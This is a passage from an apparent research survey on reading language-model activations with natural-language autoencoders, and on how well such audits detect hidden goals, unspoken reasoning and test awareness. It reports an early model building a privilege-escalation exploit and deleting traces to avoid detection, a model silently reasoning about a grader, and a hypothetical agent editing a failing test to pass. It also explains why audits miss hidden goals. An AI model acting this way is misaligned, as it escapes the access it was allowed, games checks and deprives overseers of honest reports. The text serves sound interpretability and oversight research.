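*h*′ = *h* + α ‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

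The number α sets the size of the change relative to the length of the activation. To reduce noise, the vectors from five descriptions were averaged, and the whole procedure was repeated 10 times. The change made odd answers much more common, and its effect was larger than that of a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the change had not simply confused the model.

A similar edit to the rabbit couplet had produced the new rhyme about half the time, but that edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. The edited description of the reward mentioned a penalty for even numbers but nothing that favored odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the situation, which then influenced its choice of number.

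Šekrst and Geld favor a weaker interpretation. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers carry a penalty. They think the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but that the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain answer.

A simpler explanation is that the vector only erased the information about the reward. The user asked for an odd number, so the model gives one when there is no reward, and erasing the reward would have the same effect as replacing it with a penalty. Comparison with a random vector doesn't rule this out, since a random vector is unlikely to erase that information. A better test would use a prompt where a penalty and the absence of a reward lead to different answers.

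The effect is also fragile. The model's preference for even numbers depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Their experiment is good evidence that a description can identify a state that affects the output, but it gives little indication of how often descriptions of ordinary conversations do so.

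### Explaining odd behavior in audits

The language-switching case had a more convincing outcome because the descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they then looked for and found. The verbalizer's descriptions had pointed to a real cause, even if they exaggerated the model's interest in Russian, and whether or not the model "believed" anything about the user.

Findings about unspoken reasoning are harder to confirm. Besides the script with the No_macro_used variable, Bazzani and Mossing mention a more serious case from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model devised an exploit that gave it greater privileges on a computer system, then removed the evidence. According to descriptions of its activations, the cleanup was an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit were deliberately made to look innocuous.

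As with the script, a reader of the transcript could have suspected this from the actions alone, because deleting the traces of an exploit has few innocent explanations. In such a case, the descriptions are most useful for telling concealment from routine tidying, which can look the same in the transcript. But the verbalizer would also be most likely to infer a motive from the action in such a case.

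Bazzani and Mossing also report that NLAs turned up unspoken reasoning in Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In some cases the model seemed to be thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one. These cases avoid one problem with the deleted test file in the Mythos Preview audit, where the instructions referred to a reward. Here the verbalizer could not have picked up the idea of a grader from an explicit mention in the prompt. It might still have associated the style of a training task with grading, an objection Šekrst and Geld raise in another setting.

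Such cases come from searches for suspicious behavior, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model reasons about graders, or how often that reasoning is missing from the descriptions. But they do show that descriptions can give auditors a specific hypothesis to pursue when the transcript suggests none. The hypothesis deserves more weight if evidence outside the description, such as a training example or a change in behavior, can confirm it.

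### Knowledge that a model doesn't report

A model can use information to predict text without being able to state it when asked. Bazzani and Mossing call this latent knowledge. In a test for it, they found that Qwen3-8B usually answered questions about passages more accurately from descriptions of four to eight activations than from the passages themselves. The passages were blog posts by writers in three age groups, prose from three historical periods, and English essays by writers with nine different native languages. A writer's age group, period or native language should help a model predict the next word. Native speakers of Japanese and Thai, for instance, may make different mistakes in English. But a chatbot's training is unlikely to have taught it to name these attributes.

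The result does not carry over to stronger models. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 answered these questions much more accurately than Qwen3-8B, so descriptions have less to add. Whether knowledge counts as latent therefore depends on the model. Opus 4.8 may easily identify a historical period that Qwen3-8B can't name from a page of prose. An overseer of Qwen3-8B who wanted to know the period could give the page to a stronger model instead of using the descriptions.

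Researchers lose this option when the model they are examining is itself the strongest available. To run the same test on such a model, Bazzani and Mossing suggest finding attributes that would help it predict text but that it can't reliably name. Researchers don't need to be able to infer these attributes themselves if they have records of the right answers, such as a user profile that gives a blogger's age.

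Knowledge about causes seems harder to recover than knowledge about the text. In Bazzani and Mossing's test of misleading hints, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. A judge then tried to tell from a description whether the square had influenced the answer.

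Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar setup to test whether descriptions reported that the squares marked correct answers. A description can report this pattern in the text without showing whether the square influenced the model, which depends on what the model would have done without it. Bazzani and Mossing point to a related study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. An overseer who learns from a description that a model noticed a hint, a grader or a test therefore still doesn't know whether the model would have acted differently without it.

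### When nothing suspicious appears

Content has appeared most readily in descriptions when it is broad, lasts for many tokens and is relevant to what the model is writing at the time. Examples include a user's supposed native language, the format of a benchmark and the theme behind a biased answer. Counterfactual influences and quirks that the current conversation doesn't touch on have been much harder to find.

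Some of this pattern may come from how people read descriptions. Because verbalizers invent details, Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and give less weight to single claims. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it means they will rarely act on a goal or suspicion that appears in only one description. Researchers also publish the cases in which they found something interesting in the descriptions.

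It would be a mistake, then, to clear a model because its descriptions look innocent. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. An audit would find such a goal 13% of the time, as in the Haiku 3.5 experiment without training data, and would never report one that wasn't there. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal becomes

(0.10 × 0.87) / (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90) ≈ 0.088

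The audit lowered the probability from 10% to about 9%. An audit that found hidden goals 90% of the time would have lowered it to about 1%.

Even this small reassurance depends on knowing the detection rate, and the 13% comes from a model with a planted goal that drove dozens of habits. Šekrst and Geld point out that a production model has no planted goal to check the descriptions against. They worry that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will clear a model because its descriptions mention no problem. In the blackmail test, the descriptions often omitted a suspicion that the model had written down, so they could presumably also miss an unwritten one.

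Repeating the audit helps only if the runs can fail for different reasons. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance of success and all failed, the overseer's estimate would fall from 10% to under 3%. But all ten would probably use the same verbalizer at the same layer, and if that layer is the wrong one, as the later layer was in Haiku 3.5, more runs would not help.

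## Uncertainty and several possibilities held at once

An activation can encode a strong tendency toward one action and weak tendencies toward two others, and its values record the proportions. A verbalizer has to convert this into a sentence, and the simplest sentence names only one action. An overseer who reads it may think the model has decided on that action when it is only leaning toward it.

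### A state that favors three actions

Suppose a coding agent's test has just failed, and its activation favors three next actions. The agent will report the failure with probability 0.55, rerun the test with probability 0.30, and edit the test so that it passes with probability 0.15. The entropy of this distribution is

−0.55 log₂ 0.55 − 0.30 log₂ 0.30 − 0.15 log₂ 0.15 ≈ 1.4 bits

Three equally likely actions would have 1.6 bits, so the choice is far from settled. The verbalizer writes "plans to report the failure".

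Suppose a one-sentence summary of an agent's internal state names only its most likely action, but the agent will do something else 45% of the time. The overseer can't learn from the summary that there were alternatives, what they were or how likely they were. In 100 such situations the agent would edit a test about 15 times, and the overseer might read the same reassuring description each time.

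If the overseer takes the sentence to mean a 98% chance of reporting and 1% for each alternative, the KL divergence between the true odds and the overseer's is 1.6 bits. If the verbalizer had instead written "will probably report the failure, may rerun the test, and has a small chance of editing it", an overseer who read this as 60%, 30% and 10% would be off by only 0.02 bits. The exact percentages hardly matter as long as the description names the alternatives and roughly ranks them.

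The longer sentence would easily fit in a description, but, as with the rare flag, reconstruction training would barely reward it. Suppose the activation is a weighted sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one for each action:

*h* = 0.55*a* + 0.30*b* + 0.15*c*

Squared error depends on the squares of these weights. Reporting the failure accounts for 73% of the activation's squared length, rerunning the test for 22% and editing it for only 5%. Real activations may not store probabilities this way, but squaring would still shrink the share of any weakly represented option.

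A prose summary can show that a model is undecided, as when descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal states mentioned both odd and even answers. But a phrase such as "weighing odd and even" could equally describe a 50-50 split or a 90-10 split.

### What a hedge refers to

Confidence is the probability of a single answer, which is 0.55 for reporting the failure. Spread is how the probability is distributed over all the answers. If the other 0.45 belonged to a single alternative, the entropy would be 1.0 bits, and if it were split evenly among nine, the entropy would be 2.4 bits. An overseer who knows only that the model is 55% confident can't tell these cases apart.

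A hedge in a description may also reflect the verbalizer's uncertainty about what the activation represents. In the Mythos Preview case, a description of the script with the strange variable included "possibly to cheat detection". The model may have been only partly inclined to cheat, or it may have had a definite motive that the verbalizer was unsure about.

Training on reconstruction does little to separate the agent's uncertainty from the verbalizer's. Suppose the agent has settled on one of three actions, represented by the vectors *a*, *b* and *c*, but the verbalizer assigns them probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is then 0.55*a* + 0.30*b* + 0.15*c*, which is also the vector for an agent that is undecided between the actions with those same weights. A verbalizer could use the same words in both cases without losing any reward.

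### How well models summarize their own answers

Models are poor at describing the spread of their own answers. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from a model and asked the same model to describe, in a single summary, which answers it considered possible and how likely each was.

SelfReflect scores the summary by giving a judge model another sampled answer with one word missing. The judge predicts the word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the summary. If the summary carried the same information as the answers, the two predictions would match. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. In 93% of test comparisons, the metric scored a complete summary better than one that left out some possibilities or details. A language model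 asked to rate the summaries directly did so in only 47%.

The table gives scores for four of the models, multiplied by 1,000. The greedy answer is what a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, with no mention of alternatives.

| Model | Greedy answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
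| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |

Asking for a summary usually led to a lower score than using the greedy answer alone. A few models, most of them small, improved by a point or two. Models trained specifically to reason did no better. The greedy answer is a strong baseline because a model often gives the same answer every time (Qwen2.5 72B did so for half of the questions), in which case that answer is the ideal summary.

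Kirchhof and colleagues also checked whether Qwen2.5 72B's summaries listed several possibilities when its answers varied. The summaries did so 85% of the time when the sampled answers differed, but also about two-thirds of the time when they agreed, so a list of alternatives was only weak evidence that the model was uncertain.

Summaries improved when the researchers put 10 or 20 sampled answers back into the prompt. On one set of questions, these summaries scored 88, slightly better than the 90 for summaries people wrote from samples (lower is better). The models could evidently write a good summary when given the answers, but they couldn't work out the spread of answers without sampling. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries improved its scores on the training questions but not on new ones.

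A verbalizer receives the activation directly, so it might do better. Researchers could test this with almost the same method, by sampling the target model's next action many times and checking how well the verbalizer's description predicts those actions.

### Training models to express uncertainty

Newer work measures whether a model's wording matches its confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual score for a response of *L* sentences:

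*F* = 1 − (1/*L*) Σ |dec(*s*) − conf(*s*)|

Here dec(*s*) is how decisive sentence *s* sounds, from 0 to 1, and conf(*s*) is the model's confidence in it. Researchers estimate that confidence by sampling again and checking how often the new answers agree. A model is faithfully calibrated when its decisiveness matches its confidence, and factually calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that states the same wrong date with complete certainty every time is faithfully calibrated but factually miscalibrated. Faithful calibration matters more to an overseer who wants to know the model's state.

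According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the best current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of this measure that weights every level of confidence equally. These scores are poor, because a model could get about 0.75 by always sounding half certain, without tracking its confidence at all. If it always sounded certain, it would get about 0.5, since its error would average 0.5 across all levels of confidence.

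Training can help. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. They rewarded scores close to the model's consistency across samples, and also had the model predict how well its scores would match. If the true match is *F* and the prediction is *P*, the accuracy of the prediction is

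*Z* = 1 − (*P* − *F*)²

When a response was more faithful than its group's average, training multiplied the reinforcement for faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. The researchers report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Another model then converts the scores into ordinary hedges. But the reference values for the scores come from repeated sampling, and the scores cover only confidence in each sentence, not the alternatives to it.

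Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to produce the kind of list the coding example needed. In one medical case, the model listed tuberculosis at 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.30 each. The reward counts the correct answers in the list and subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidences:

reward = Σ *c*ᵢ − (1/*K*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²

*K* is the number of answers, *q*ᵢ is the stated confidence in answer *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. On a medical dataset, the three diagnoses the model listed were always different. Three separate samples from a model trained to give one diagnosis and a confidence were distinct only about half of the time and took nearly three times as many tokens. But the first diagnosis listed was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

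This reward teaches a model which diagnoses are likely to be true, so a well-calibrated list could still differ from what the model itself leans toward. There is also no correct answer to what an agent will do next, so an overseer would have to replace *c*ᵢ with the actions the agent took.

### Counting mentions across descriptions

The percentages from NLA studies measure neither confidence nor spread. An awareness score of 20% means that in a fifth of transcripts, at least one of 50 descriptions mentioned a test. The model could be certain of a test in that fifth and suspect nothing in the rest, or it could faintly suspect a test in every transcript, with only about one description in 225 mentioning it. In the second case, the score would be 4% with 10 descriptions per transcript and 59% with 200, even though the model's credence (the probability it gives to being tested) would be the same.

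An overseer could instead generate many descriptions of the same activation and count how often each possibility appears. Suppose the verbalizer named each of the coding agent's three actions with the same probability the agent gave it. The edit to the test has a 15% probability, so the chance that 20 descriptions would all miss it is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. With 100 descriptions, the share mentioning the edit would usually fall between 8% and 22%, which is accurate enough for a rough estimate.

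But the verbalizer's training doesn't tie these frequencies to the target model's odds. Reinforcement learning favors whichever description best reconstructs the activation, so the verbalizer could learn to mention reporting the failure nearly every time. Puri and colleagues note that such training often makes a model give a single dominant answer. An activation that encodes a definite plan could also produce varied descriptions because the verbalizer reads it poorly. Repeated sampling shows what the verbalizer tends to write about an activation, but it can't reveal an option that the verbalizer never mentions.

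The overseer can check the frequencies of actions by running the target model 100 times from the same point and counting what it does. If the descriptions mention the edit in 2% of cases and the agent makes it in 15%, the overseer knows to correct for the difference. This check doesn't work for a suspicion of being tested, because a suspicion isn't an action the overseer can count. Even with actions, varied behavior doesn't prove that the activation held several plans, because a random choice of words a few tokens later may have decided the outcome.

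### Reasoning without words

In ordinary chain of thought, a model must choose one token before it can take the next step. That token then represents the model's reasoning so far, and alternatives survive only in the activations at earlier positions. Some researchers have removed the need to choose a token, so the model passes on the whole vector.

The best-known method is Coconut, which *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced. The model processes the question as usual. It then takes the vector from the final layer at the last position and uses it directly as the next input, where the embedding of a chosen token would normally go:

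*h*ₜ₊₁ = TF(*h*₁, …, *h*ₜ)

TF stands for a full pass through the model. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, a special token switches the model back to words for its answer. Training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps one at a time with continuous thoughts, until no written steps remain.

An overseer of such a model has no chain of thought to read, so a description of the vectors is more valuable. It may also be harder to write, because one vector might contain several lines of reasoning at once. Researchers call this superposition, but it differs from the superposition hypothesis, which is about overlapping features.

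The evidence in the original work came from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented categories. A typical puzzle gives facts such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The researchers made the model switch to words after one or two continuous thoughts and examined its probabilities for the next category. After one thought, the leading category was "lempus" at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87. They interpreted this as a search that explores several branches before narrowing down. That is possible, but ordinary models also assign probabilities to many next words, so the 0.33 alone is weak evidence of a parallel search.

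### How one vector could hold several paths

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved that a model with only two layers could search this way. The model receives a starting node, two candidate destinations and the one-way links between nodes in a network, and has to decide which candidate can be reached from the starting node.

In their construction, every node has its own direction *u*, perpendicular to all the others. The continuous thought after *c* steps is

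*t*_c = (1/√*n*_c) Σ *u*_v, summed over the *n*_c nodes within *c* steps of the start

For example, suppose the start *r* leads to *a* and *b*, *a* leads to *d*, and *b* leads to *e*. After one step the thought is the sum of the directions for *r*, *a* and *b*, divided by √3. After two steps it also includes *d* and *e*, and the divisor is √5.

The first layer copies the two ends of each link into the token that marks that link. In the second layer, the thought attends to every link that begins at a node it already contains and adds the node at the other end. An MLP then removes stray weak signals and gives all the nodes equal weight. The model answers with whichever candidate is more strongly present in the final thought.

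This takes at most as many thoughts as the network's diameter, which is the largest number of steps needed to get from one node to another. The best known method for fixed-depth models that reason in words takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues did not prove that reasoning in words has to take that many steps.

They also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles. It solved nearly all of them, while a 12-layer model that reasoned in words solved 83%. At the first step, its attention to links from nodes it could already reach averaged 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other links. Training supplied only the correct path for each puzzle, so the model developed the broader search without examples of one. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains this theoretically in a simplified two-layer model.

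A description that named one node would omit most of such a thought, but a complete description could still be short. Specifying 10 nodes out of 40 takes about 30 bits, and 150 tokens of ordinary English carry about 550. Reconstruction training might encourage a complete list, because with 10 equally weighted nodes, each one named would account for a tenth of the vector's squared length and so improve the reconstruction. The lopsided state in the coding example is harder for an NLA because its least likely option contributes so little to the vector.

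### Whether trained models search in parallel

Most models in later tests did not use their continuous thoughts this way. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared models with no training in latent reasoning, models fine-tuned for it, and models trained on it from scratch.

The test of the untrained case used Soft Thinking, which replaces each chosen token with an average of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, swapping one averaged token at a time for the single most probable token barely changed the model's internal vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. The swap often discarded little information because the weights had an average entropy of only 0.26 bits. When the entropy was high, the candidates were mostly alternative prepositions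 or punctuation marks, not different lines of reasoning.

For the trained models, they removed the continuous thoughts and measured how much accuracy fell on ProsQA or a simplified version of it.

| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
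| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models did not need their thoughts to reach the answer. In fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was the leading candidate before the first thought and remained so throughout. The model seems to have computed the answer while processing the question, then copied it forward. Models trained from scratch depended heavily on their thoughts, which gave most weight to the correct next node and some to its neighbors, as the theory predicts.

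Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining is partly responsible, because it teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers. They gave Pythia-1B an equal mixture of several tokens and measured the entropy of its predictions at each layer. Entropy fell sharply in the last layers of the finished model but stayed high in early versions from the same training run. Vector width also mattered. Among models with about 15 million parameters trained from scratch, a 2-layer model with 768 numbers per vector reached 96% accuracy and lost most of it without thoughts, while a 12-layer model with 320 numbers per vector reached 72% and hardly used them.

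These tests identify candidates from the model's predictions over its vocabulary, so they could miss alternatives represented in another form, such as two overall strategies for a proof. They also do not establish whether ordinary activations contain competing plans.

### Decoding continuous thoughts into ordinary steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion about logic puzzles but had more encouraging results on arithmetic. They applied two methods, Coconut and CODI, to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, using six continuous thoughts for each method. CODI trains a model to reason in vectors alongside one that reasons in words, and aligns the two models' internal states at a key token.

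The first test was to cut the reasoning short and check when the answer stopped changing. On ProsQA and a simpler set of logic puzzles, models that reasoned in continuous thoughts rarely needed any of them to reach their usual answer. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their written steps, depending on the task.

Latent reasoning models had nonetheless scored higher on ProsQA than models that answered immediately. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer immediately, reason in words or reason in vectors, so that all three modes shared the same training. The advantage of reasoning in vectors almost disappeared. On the logic puzzles, Coconut did no better than immediate answering, and CODI scored within 0.4 percentage points of it. The earlier advantage probably came from training on worked solutions, not from reasoning in vectors.

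The models did use their continuous thoughts on grade-school arithmetic, and many of these thoughts were readable. One problem was to find the total time for three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted the thoughts into the words those thoughts made most likely, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order, matching the steps 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

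They then searched the ten likeliest tokens at each thought for a complete worked solution, which could also use numbers from the question. They found one for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model and method. Solutions borrowed from other problems matched only 2% to 8% of the time, so the search was not just finding numbers by chance. For most of the models, the thoughts contained the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them, so the rate for these models fell to between 8% and 17% when the search excluded numbers from the question.

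An overseer usually has no worked solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore proposed possible steps from the decoded numbers and tested each one by changing a number in the question. If a thought seems to contain 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 10 to 11 should change the 30 to 33. They tried three such changes per step. For Coconut on GPT-2, every step passed at least one test in 93% of correct answers, and every step passed all three in 67%. The method found verified solutions much less often when the answer was wrong, by as much as 62 percentage points, and an overseer would most want to understand those cases. It also worked much less well for Coconut on Llama than on GPT-2.

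The continuous thoughts in these models seem to be mostly compressed versions of ordinary steps, and a short description could convey them. That may be because Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. The largest model trained in latent reasoning in these studies had 1.7 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B had no such training. A larger model that learned to reason in vectors without written solutions might use the vectors quite differently, and reading off the most likely words from them might then reveal much less.

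## Hidden reasoning, plans and conditional behaviour

Models that write out a chain of thought also do some reasoning that they don't write down. An overseer may want to know which steps a model is computing now, what plan it has already formed, or how it would act under certain conditions. A step has to pass through the activations while the model computes it, and a plan usually stays there until the model carries it out. A disposition to act differently under certain conditions may not be in the activations at all, and researchers have learned the least about such dispositions from descriptions of internal states.

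### Steps in a mathematics problem

A model that answers a mathematics problem with no written work has to do any reasoning internally. Bazzani and Mossing compare their mathematics test, on which scores fell with longer training, to an earlier evaluation of the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. That evaluation used about 900 problems, two-thirds from American middle school competitions and the rest from Hungarian high school competitions. The verbalizer described the activation at the last token before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded each description on whether it gave the model's answer, its method, its intermediate values, a coherent line of reasoning and, for wrong answers, the mistake.

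One problem asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description for Gemma mentioned the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2, which is nearly a complete solution. Most descriptions contained much less. Gemma solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems, and in 76% of those cases the description at least hinted at thinking that could have led to the answer. Only 16% resembled a chain of thought. When Gemma was wrong, 14% of descriptions contained such a hint and one of the 78 resembled a chain of thought. Llama's results were similar, and the descriptions for Qwen were of little use.

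Of the descriptions for Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set, only two identified a mistake that plausibly explained the answer. In one case, Gemma had to find the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. It answered 561 instead of 6, and the description indicated that it was looking for the smallest pseudoprime, a composite number that passes a test for primes. 561 is the smallest composite number that passes one such test in its strictest form. When the researchers edited the mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the resulting vector, it answered 6. But Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without the description. Across 65 problems, steering with the matching vector corrected 11 answers, and steering with a vector from another problem corrected 10.

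The hints of reasoning could also come from the verbalizer. If it can recover the problem and the likely answer from the activation, it can work out plausible steps itself. This is easier when the answer is right, which would explain why the descriptions looked better for correct answers. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up descriptions from the problem statements, without any activations. A single made-up description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten was as good.

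The NLAs reconstruct activations too coarsely to settle the matter. In one word problem, the researchers varied the price of a can of soup, the kind of detail that the steps of a calculation depend on. For all three models, the average activation across these variants was a better estimate of any one variant's activation than the NLA's reconstruction was.

Some of the steps may also happen after the layer the NLA reads. A linear probe predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time from the last layer, but did no better than always guessing "1" from the NLA's layer. The probe had little training data, so this is only suggestive. The researchers concluded that these NLAs can possibly surface hidden reasoning, but definitely not reliably. That seems right for these three models. A stronger model solves more such problems internally, so its NLA would have more reasoning to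 report.

### A number computed in advance

A finished result seems easier to find than the steps that produced it. In the rigged-calculator case, descriptions and an attribution graph both indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had computed 491 before the tool returned 492. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both results, but more strongly to its own.

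The two methods can fail in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence. A verbalizer might do the arithmetic itself from an activation that encodes only the problem. An attribution graph can't do that, although it has errors of its own. Neither method recovered the steps from the problem to 491.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive anyone, because the descriptions mentioned deception only at the answer. The system prompt makes the case harder to judge because it described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons but also told the model to report results accurately.

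An overseer could have guessed the explanation without the descriptions or the graph. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described the behavior to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five hypotheses. In all 20 attempts, the first hypothesis was that the model had computed the answer itself and relied on that answer over the tool's. For three other published NLA case studies, the correct cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The descriptions and the graph still provided evidence for the explanation, and that evidence is harder to get than a guess.

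### A planned rhyme

Researchers can test for a plan by changing it before the model acts on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the rabbit couplet, whose first line is about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". In one description, they edited every part that belonged to the rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then used the edit to steer Opus 4.6 at the line break, by the same method as in the reward experiment.

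The rhyme changed in about half the samples. Adding enough of the vector eliminated "rabbit" and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. Some lines were incoherent, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a vector leaves most of the original activation in place, including anything the description missed. Direct patching is a harder test because it discards the original. If *z*′ is the edited description, the new activation is

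*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ · AR(*z*′) / ‖AR(*z*′)‖

At that token, the later layers then receive only what the text and the reconstructor supply. The replacement changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, so a description can contain enough of a plan for the model to act on it. Opus 4.6 still rhymed with "rabbit", so it must have gotten the rhyme from somewhere else, perhaps by recomputing it from the first line.

The experiment doesn't show that the verbalizer read the plan from the activation, because it could have guessed "rabbit" from the words "carrot" and "grab it" in the line. A stricter test would use a first line with several equally natural rhymes and check whether the description matches the one the model later uses. Even then, a rhyme planned one line ahead would be weak evidence about the plans that worry overseers, which may have to last through hours of other work.

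### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers can learn how a model would have behaved under different conditions by changing the prompt and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues automated this for behavior that occurs naturally, mostly in real user conversations. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out something unexpected and runs about 10 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to find the cause.

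In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After Opus renamed them "a" and "b", the number of answers with the error fell from 26 of 30 to one. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They used only clear cases, in which the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points for true claims and by no more than 15 for false ones. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. Each NLA call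 returned descriptions for up to 32 tokens.

The table shows how Opus and two other models doing the same job scored on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predicting model | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
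|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any of the three, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target model either. Allowing more calls or more tokens per call didn't change the results, and neither did giving Opus a description of every token in the shorter transcripts.

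The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behavior, but not that one caused the other. For 479 claims in one subset, the edit did change the behavior. A judge model found an NLA description that explicitly stated the cause for three of them (0.6%). When the judge searched every token instead of only those Opus had chosen, the rate rose to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the claims whose edit changed the behavior, but also for 30% of those whose edit had no effect. Adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions changed AUROC by 0.001.

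The descriptions changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four-fifths of those changes were toward predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one case, Gemma had to write about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected", and it invented a story about his secret charity work. Changing "crew" to "fans" removed the charity work. The description at "crew" mentioned only a television show from the 1960s, so Opus lowered its estimate that the edit would matter from 0.34 to 0.20. A human overseer could easily make the same mistake when a description doesn't mention a cause.

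Opus was sometimes right to conclude that an edit would have no effect. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM, which can't generate text, for a chatbot. The edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, and Opus correctly inferred that the reminder wouldn't help.

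These results seem to conflict with the audits in which the same tools exposed planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted secret stands out because it shows up as content that is nowhere in the prompt. Ordinary behavior is usually caused by something in the prompt, so a description that mentions that cause looks unremarkable. Denamganaï argues formally for a similar conclusion, that an activation reader can outperform a transcript reader on secrets that fine-tuning has added and the conversation omits.

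Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether better tools would improve the results. The activations may contain the link between cause and behavior even though the tools miss it, or the link may be recoverable only from the weights. The best achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

### Whether a hint mattered

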